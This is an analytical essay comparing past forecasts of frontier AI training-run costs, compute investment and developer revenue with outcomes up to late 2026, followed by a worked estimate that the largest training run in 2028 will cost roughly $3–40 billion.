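In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her spending forecast has a starting sum, a doubling time and a cap. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the relevant passages.

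Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, in 2020 dollars, which required spending to double about every six months. She expected the cost to reach $100 billion by 2040, which means doubling every 2.3 years after 2025. Her report rounds this to about two years, while Hadshar lists 2.5 years from Cotra's model. For the 2040 figure, Cotra noted that the largest technology companies held $50–100 billion in cash, and she thought one of them might borrow 10–50% of its market value of about $1 trillion. She divided the total by 2 to 10 to allow for staff and experiments.

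Cotra capped her forecast of spending on a training run at 1% of the largest economy's annual output, which would be $315 billion for the United States today. She based the cap on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which she put at 1.7% and 3.6% of a year's output. Those percentages count each project's spending over several years, so a run at her cap would take a larger share of output than either project did in its busiest year.

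Grok 4, the most expensive known training run of 2025, cost about $490 million, and Cotra's starting sum was about twice that. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* had criticised the sum as too high, and Cotra became less confident in 2022 after technology shares fell. But her growth rate was too low, because she assumed spending would double every two years, or grow 1.4× a year, while the cost of the largest run has recently grown about threefold a year. If that growth has continued since Grok 4, the cost passed her forecast around autumn 2026.

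Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also finds that Ajeya Cotra's forecast of willingness to spend was close. Her bigger mistake was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. As a result, her date for advanced AI now looks about twenty years too late, even though her spending forecast was fairly good.

Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a much lower median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for $200–450 million of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, so the median was 6 to 13 times too low. It was also below the $40 million cost of GPT-4, which came out within five months of the tournament.

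Many of the tournament's forecasters started from current costs and added a modest increase. They argued that costs had stayed near $10 million, that Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. One team cited Carey's post, noting that costs on his trend would by then have exceeded the largest companies' budgets. That was a reason to expect growth slower than tenfold a year, but it gave little support to a forecast of almost no growth.

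### Extending the cost trend

Cottier and colleagues found that training costs were growing 2.4× a year and, by extending that trend, forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The cost of training GPT-6 Astra may have passed $1 billion since then. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, the run would have cost $0.9 billion. Cheaper computing since Grok 4 could lower that to about $0.6 billion. The worked formula for Grok 4, with H100s at $2 an hour and 30% utilisation, gives $1.7 billion. The forecast was therefore about right, though nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the run cost more than $1 billion.

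Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extends a similar trend to 2030, but measures the purchase price of the hardware in the largest cluster. The table's last column converts that price to an amortised cost, using the rule that three months of training uses up about 8% of the value of new hardware.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | What happens | Three-month run |
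|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | companies finish the clusters already under way, then progress disappoints and investment levels off | $2.4 billion |
| Median | $200 billion | revenue keeps growing and supports further investment | $16 billion |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | investors expect widespread automation soon, and builders get past red tape | $80 billion |

In its first draft, Epoch AI put the median at $300 billion and the aggressive case at $2 trillion. It then added up the power needed to train every model in each scenario. In the median case, all the models together use about five times the compute of the largest run. The power totals for 2030 looked too high, so Epoch AI lowered both figures. The final median requires growth of 2.3× a year from about $3 billion in early 2025, somewhat slower than the past trend of about 3×. Even after the cut, the aggressive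 scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training, while most projections put all AI power demand in 2030 at around 100 gigawatts.

Epoch AI also used judgement to set the scenarios. It asked 13 of its staff for forecasts in March 2025 and chose paths that roughly matched their averages. It tested its method on past data, but only for training compute and the number of models above each threshold, so the test does not directly support the spending paths.

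So far, investment is at or above the median path, which reaches about $16 billion at the end of 2026. The hardware in Colossus 2 would cost $15–30 billion today, based on Epoch AI's 2023 price of $24,000–48,000 per H100 (including servers and networking) and its assumed improvement of 1.3× a year. A single training run may use much less than the whole cluster, but the largest cluster in 2026 may already cost about as much as the conservative scenario allows for 2030.

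### Arguments from company finances

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument of this kind in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated the growth of training clusters and argued that companies could pay for them because AI revenue could become very large. For example, if a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers bought an AI add-on for $100 a month, the add-on would bring in $140 billion a year. Companies expecting that much revenue could spend their own cash and borrow the rest.

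| Year | Largest cluster | Capacity in H100-equivalents | All AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | tens of billions of dollars | 1 million | $500 billion |
| 2028 | hundreds of billions | 10 million | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | over $1 trillion | 100 million | $8 trillion |

The first row has held up very well. Colossus 2 is somewhat larger than he expected, and the hyperscalers' AI capex is about $600 billion in 2026. The second row looks doubtful, since the largest site Epoch AI lists for January 2028 will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Revenue also came in a different way than forecast, mostly from coding and other business use charged by the token.

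Bank and brokerage analysts forecast each company's capex from its accounts and its guidance to investors. The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026) reports that their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. It now looks likely to end the year around $770 billion. The companies kept raising their guidance, so forecasts based on the January guidance were bound to be too low.

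Developers also make projections, usually for investors. OpenAI projected revenue of $12.7 billion for 2025 and earned $13.1 billion. Anthropic projected $2.2 billion for the same year and earned about $4.5 billion. Anthropic's base case for 2027 was $12 billion, with up to $34.5 billion if things went well. It passed the base case in the first half of 2026, and by the end of September it had earned $33.2 billion that year.

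OpenAI has been worse at forecasting its spending. It has had to sharply raise its forecast of 2026 cash burn and its long-term compute target, and its annualised revenue is now well below the year-end figure it expected in October.

Cotra has also forecast revenue, on her blog Planned Obsolescence. In December 2024 she expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $17 billion of annualised revenue a year later. They reached $30.5 billion. She had started from a 2024 figure of $4.5 billion, which was probably too low. The same growth rate applied to the more likely figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of $24 billion. For December 2026 she forecast $110 billion, with a 60% chance of a figure between $60 billion and $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $130 billion by the end of October.

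### Models in which investment responds to automation

The methods so far treat investment as a trend or a judgement. In GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, investment depends on what automation would be worth. More compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and higher output can pay for more compute. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI so as to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner increases investment in compute until

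value of a dollar of consumption today = present value of what an extra dollar of compute makes possible later

This rule justifies enormous spending if AI can eventually do most work. Suppose $1 trillion of compute has a 10% chance of making a technology arrive one year sooner, and that technology adds $22 trillion to world output, the value of all the work people can do remotely. The expected gain is $2.2 trillion, so the planner would spend the money. With default settings, the ideal level of AI investment in GATE is many times what companies actually spent in 2025.

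The main criticism is that no such planner exists. A developer that captured a tenth of the gain in this example would expect $0.22 trillion from spending $1 trillion, so it would not invest. Real investors also don't know how much compute automation requires, and they cannot borrow freely against output that may arrive in ten years. GATE is therefore more useful for estimating what investment would be worthwhile under given assumptions than for predicting what companies will do. The gap between its results and actual spending is weak evidence against its assumptions about automation, because competition, limited credit and uncertainty would produce the same gap.

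### Forecasts and outcomes

In the last column, a number above 1 means that the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Outcome or latest figure | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trend, 2018 | growth in the largest run's compute, 2017 to 2020 | 400× | under 2× | under 0.005 |
| Cotra, 2020 | most expensive run by 2025 | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.5 |
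| Superforecasters, 2022 | most expensive run by end of 2024 | $35 million | $200–450 million | 6–13 |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | most expensive run by 2027 | over $1 billion | $0.6–1.7 billion | about 1 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI investment in 2026 | $500 billion | $600 billion | 1.2 |
| Epoch AI median, 2025 | largest cluster, end of 2026 | $16 billion | $15–30 billion | 0.9–1.8 |
| Analysts, January 2026 | hyperscaler capex in 2026 | $485 billion | $770 billion | 1.6 |
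| OpenAI, 2025 | its revenue in 2025 | $12.7 billion | $13.1 billion | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | its revenue in 2025 | $2.2 billion | $4.5 billion | 2.0 |
| Cotra, December 2024 | annualised revenue of three developers, end of 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion | 1.8 |
| Cotra, for December 2026 | the same, end of 2026 | $110 billion | $130 billion in October, without xAI | 1.2 so far |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | its annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $70 billion | $50 billion in November | 0.7 so far |

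Extending the cost trend has best predicted the cost of the largest training run. Extending the compute trend from 2018 gave by far the worst forecast. It was too high because it used a growth rate from a few years in which budgets started very small. The superforecasters' estimates were too low because they assumed that growth was nearly over.

The table covers well-known forecasts, and the outcomes it lists are often estimates. An unreleased training run could also have cost more than any in the table, which matters most for Cotra's $1 billion forecast because it included runs that developers never announced.

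### Whether the next forecast will also be too low

Most of the forecasts of revenue and capex were too low, but they are not independent tests, because several missed for the same reason. Coding agents raised Anthropic's revenue far above plan, so Anthropic ordered more computing, and its suppliers raised their capex.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that participants underestimated AI progress but greatly overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed only 0.01 million. On the questions resolved so far, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

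Past forecasting errors are still some evidence about the coming year, because forecasters seem to revise too slowly. In July 2026, analysts expected the five hyperscalers' capex to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, according to The Next Web. Vanguard's later averages imply a rise of nearly $700 billion. If slow revision continues, capex in 2027 will probably exceed the current forecast of $1.1 trillion. OpenAI's recent shortfall is evidence against this, and it would matter more than the past errors if Anthropic also fell short.

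The record of past forecasts is very little help in judging forecasts for 2029 or 2030, because cautious forecasts made during a boom are too low every year until spending turns down. A forecast that British railway investment would stay at the previous year's level would have been too low by a factor of 2.6 in 1845, 2.3 in 1846 and 1.5 in 1847. Investment then fell by a quarter in 1848. Growth had slowed before that fall, but a slowdown doesn't always lead to one. Hyperscaler capex stopped growing in 2023 and then rose 56% the next year.

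A few years of growth also cannot rule out a high yearly risk that growth will stop. The cost of the largest known training run has trended upward for about six years, since GPT-3. Even if the chance of growth stopping had been 39% in each of those years, it would still have had a 5% chance of lasting all six. The risk is probably much lower than that, but the evidence for a lower risk has to come from the companies' finances and customers.

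Hyperscalers' finances have changed since most of the low forecasts were made. In 2024, they used little debt, so they could spend more than forecast without anyone else's permission. They now depend partly on lenders, who can become unwilling to lend within weeks.

Existing contracts would make a stop less abrupt, and long construction times could bring a gradual slowdown first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product. Investors would therefore prefer to scale up in steps and check their returns before each one. But longer lead times also mean that companies commit more money before they learn whether customers want the product, so a mistake could be larger.

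*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that if funding stopped growing, better chips would still let compute grow by a factor of 1.4 a year. A further 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years at that rate, compared with less than five years on the recent trend of fivefold growth a year.

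## A worked range for the cost of a training run in 2028

The largest training run of mid-2028 will probably cost between $3 billion and $40 billion, and $10 billion is a reasonable middle value. These figures combine the cost trend with what developers spend on compute. They are an illustration more than a forecast, because a developer could change one of the most important inputs at any time. All costs are at rental prices, meaning what a developer would pay to rent the chip time.

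### Extending the cost trend

Grok 4 cost $0.5–0.9 billion in July 2025, depending on the assumptions. If the largest run at that time cost about $1 billion, the largest run in mid-2028 would cost $14 billion with growth of 2.4× a year, or $43 billion with growth of 3.5×. These growth rates come from amortised costs, but Cottier and colleagues found almost the same growth when they used rental prices.

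Estimates based on newer runs are lower. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably cost $0.6–1.7 billion to train. If costs grow from that level by 2.4× a year, the largest run in mid-2028 would cost $3–8 billion. If they grow by 3.5× a year, it would cost $6–16 billion.

Another recent run seems to have cost no more. Patel says in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that pre-training Anthropic's Mythos model took less than 200 megawatts for about two months. At his price of $10–15 million per megawatt-year, that comes to at most $0.3–0.5 billion. He thinks reinforcement learning used less power than pre-training at any one site, but he does not say how long it lasted. If it cost as much as pre-training, the whole run cost at most $1 billion.

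The cost of the largest run may therefore be growing more slowly than the trend. GPT-6 Astra used about 1.9 times as much compute as Grok 4 and came out 14 months later, which is growth of only 1.7× a year. Both compute figures are uncertain estimates, and a developer may have done a larger run that it has not released. Still, this slower growth is a reason to give the $43 billion figure less weight than the $14 billion one.

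### Starting from a compute budget

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If 60% of that goes to R&D, and the final training run takes 10–25% of the R&D share, the run costs $3–7.5 billion. If the budget then grows 2× to 3× a year for two years, a final run in 2028 would cost $12–68 billion.

The upper share is high for a single run. Denain and Wu's estimates for final runs, 9.6% to 22.6% of R&D compute, cover all the models a company released in a year. Patel divides a developer's compute into 50% research, 10% development and 40% inference, which would put all final runs together at about 17% of R&D compute. OpenAI's largest run in 2024 probably took only 4–9%.

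Mythos gives a rough check on these shares. Anthropic spent about $13.4 billion on compute between July 2025 and June 2026, a period that probably includes the run. Pre-training would have taken up to 4% of that. If reinforcement learning doubled the cost, the whole run would have taken up to 7%. This fits the earlier middle case, in which the largest run takes 8% of R&D compute and about 5% of the whole budget.

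Josh You found that budgets have recently grown 3× to 4× a year, but the companies' plans for 2028 imply growth closer to 2×. OpenAI expects to have perhaps 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which would cost $120–180 billion a year at Patel's prices, and it would presumably add more during 2028. It is therefore plausible that its budget will double twice from 2026, to $200 billion. Anthropic's would be smaller if it bought only what it has already ordered, which averages about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

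If OpenAI's budget tripled twice, it would reach $450 billion. At $12.5 million per megawatt-year, that would pay for an average of 36 gigawatts in 2028, three times what the company expects to have at the start of that year.

With a $200 billion budget and the middle-case shares, the largest run costs

$200 billion × 60% × 8% = $9.6 billion

The power required is another reason to doubt the highest figures. At Patel's prices, $43 billion would rent 11–17 gigawatts for three months, which is roughly OpenAI's entire planned fleet at the start of 2028. A run could cost that much if it lasted longer or if rents rose sharply. Patel says SpaceX has already sold compute for $25–40 million per megawatt-year. But he expects most compute to cost less than $20 million per megawatt-year even at the end of 2027, because owners usually have to sign up a customer before they can borrow to build.

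### Using every chip for nine months

A run that used a developer's whole fleet of chips for nine months, slightly longer than Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest useful run, would cost 75% of a year's compute budget. For OpenAI, 75% of the budget is about $38 billion in 2026. In 2028 it would be $150 billion on a budget of $200 billion, or $338 billion on a budget of $450 billion. If the fleet doubled during the year and the run took the last nine months, the share would rise to 81%.

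No company with customers would do this. A developer with a $200 billion budget that normally uses 40% of its compute for inference would take $60 billion of computing away from customers. Even at $3 of revenue per dollar of inference compute, well below what Anthropic earned in early 2026, the developer would lose $180 billion of sales, more than the cost of the run. Many customers could leave at once, and the developer would struggle to pay the rent on the chips it was using. It would also have to stop all its experiments. Patel adds that training across many sites is hard to coordinate, and that generating more text for reinforcement learning does not necessarily improve the model.

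The calculation is still useful as an outer limit, because it does not depend on how a developer divides its compute. A run could exceed this limit only with a larger budget or someone else's chips. If the largest run cost $43 billion in mid-2028, and its cost kept growing 3.5× a year while budgets only doubled each year, it would need the whole fleet for nine months by about autumn 2030, which would put it at the limit.

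| Method | Inputs | Cost in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost trend from Grok 4 | $1 billion in mid-2025, growing 2.4× or 3.5× a year | $14–43 billion |
| Cost trend from GPT-6 Astra | $0.6–1.7 billion in September 2026, same growth | $3–16 billion |
| Budget, generous share | 10–25% of R&D compute, budget growing 2× to 3× a year | $12–68 billion |
| Budget, middle share | 8% of R&D compute, same growth | $10–22 billion |
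| Outer limit | every chip for nine months, same growth | $150–338 billion |

The $3–40 billion range excludes the top of the generous budget estimate, which combines the fastest growth with a share that few developers would give to one run.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the $9.6 billion case and changes a single input in each row.

| Change | Largest run in 2028 | Compared with the starting case |
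|---|---|---|
| None | $9.6 billion | 1.0× |
| Revenue and budget grow 1.5× a year | $5.4 billion | 0.6× |
| Budget grows 3× a year | $22 billion | 2.3× |
| Lenders withdraw, and a third of the budget's growth is lost | $7.2 billion | 0.75× |
| Inference takes 70% of compute | $4.8 billion | 0.5× |
| Inference takes 30% of compute | $11 billion | 1.2× |
| Two developers of equal size pool their capacity | $19 billion | 2.0× |
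| The five leading developers pool their capacity | $34 billion | 3.5× |
| The run takes 4% of R&D compute | $4.8 billion | 0.5× |
| The run takes every R&D chip for three months | $30 billion | 3.1× |

The run's share of R&D compute affects the result most, changing it by a factor of about six between the last two rows. Outsiders also know less about this share than about any other input, and a developer can change it without asking an investor or a supplier. Seeing a developer's detailed accounts would therefore narrow the range less than knowing how it plans to use its R&D compute.

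Slower revenue growth would mostly affect the cost of training runs after 2028, because developers have already signed many of their contracts for compute. If Anthropic's annualised revenue grew 1.5× a year from $80 billion in October 2026, it would be about $157 billion in mid-2028. At the break-even share of 73%, the company could spend $115 billion a year on compute, just under the $116 billion a year it has promised to pay, so it could not afford to order much more capacity. Its ordinary largest run would cost about $5.6 billion. If customers did not need all the chips it had to pay for, it could use some of them for a bigger run.

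How much a withdrawal by lenders would matter depends on how much of the new capacity they would have paid for. One third is close to the 32% of hyperscaler capex that new debt covered by mid-2026. Smaller data centre owners borrow a much larger share of their costs, and if two thirds of the budget's growth were lost, the run would cost $4.8 billion. The timing of the withdrawal also matters, because builders have already started work on most of the large sites that will be ready in 2028.

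Anthropic could replace some loans with its own money. It had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, according to Nolan, though this includes a credit line, which also depends on lenders. In mid-November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed terms that would have raised $56–63 billion from new shares. The listing brought in $91.6 billion from public investors.

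The usual view is that inference will take a larger share of compute as sales grow, but Patel expects its share to shrink. He argues that as each megawatt of inference earns more, a developer can pay for its whole fleet by running inference on a smaller part of it, and that the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic would rather spend the surplus on building more advanced AI than pay it out as dividends. As evidence, he points out that Anthropic has been adding more compute each month while the monthly increase in its revenue has levelled off.

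That evidence is weak. Anthropic has also cut prices, and Sacra's warning about the ratio of revenue to compute applies here too, because compute spending covers both serving customers and research. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, also objected that if a developer had 20 gigawatts and each gigawatt of inference could earn $100 billion a year, moving 10% of its compute to training would cost it $200 billion in sales. Shareholders in a newly listed company might not accept that. But even if inference took 70% of compute, the largest run would cost several times as much as GPT-6 Astra did.

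Pooling could have a larger effect, but it is the least likely of these changes. The figure for five developers assumes they keep their relative sizes from the end of 2025, when together they had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. They compete for customers, use different kinds of chips and have sites far apart, so they would probably pool capacity only under a government programme or a merger. A developer can get part of the same effect by renting a rival's chips, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, but it has to pay for them from its own budget.

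### If budgets stop growing

Suppose that OpenAI keeps spending $50 billion a year on compute until 2028. With the middle-case shares, its largest run would cost $2.4 billion, which is still more than GPT-6 Astra's $0.6–1.7 billion. If it used every R&D chip for three months, the run would cost

$50 billion × 60% × 25% = $7.5 billion

At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, $7.5 billion buys about 4×10^27 FLOP, more than four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Existing chips should be able to deliver this. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to have over 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026. If 60% of that is for R&D, each would have about 3 gigawatts for research, 15 times the most that Mythos used during pre-training. Renting 3 gigawatts for three months costs $7.5–11 billion at Patel's prices. It would be harder to make different kinds of chips in different places work on one model.

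A fixed budget would probably buy more computing by 2028, because the world's supply of AI compute would still be growing, and growing supply tends to lower rents. If a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing each year, $7.5 billion would buy about 7×10^27 FLOP two years later. Long contracts could delay much of that gain, because the developer would have to keep paying for its older chips.

Spending would have to fall a long way before the largest run became smaller than today's. With the middle-case shares, a developer needs a yearly compute budget of $12–35 billion to afford a run as expensive as GPT-6 Astra. If it uses all its R&D chips for the run for three months, it needs only $4–11 billion, which is less than OpenAI spent in 2025.
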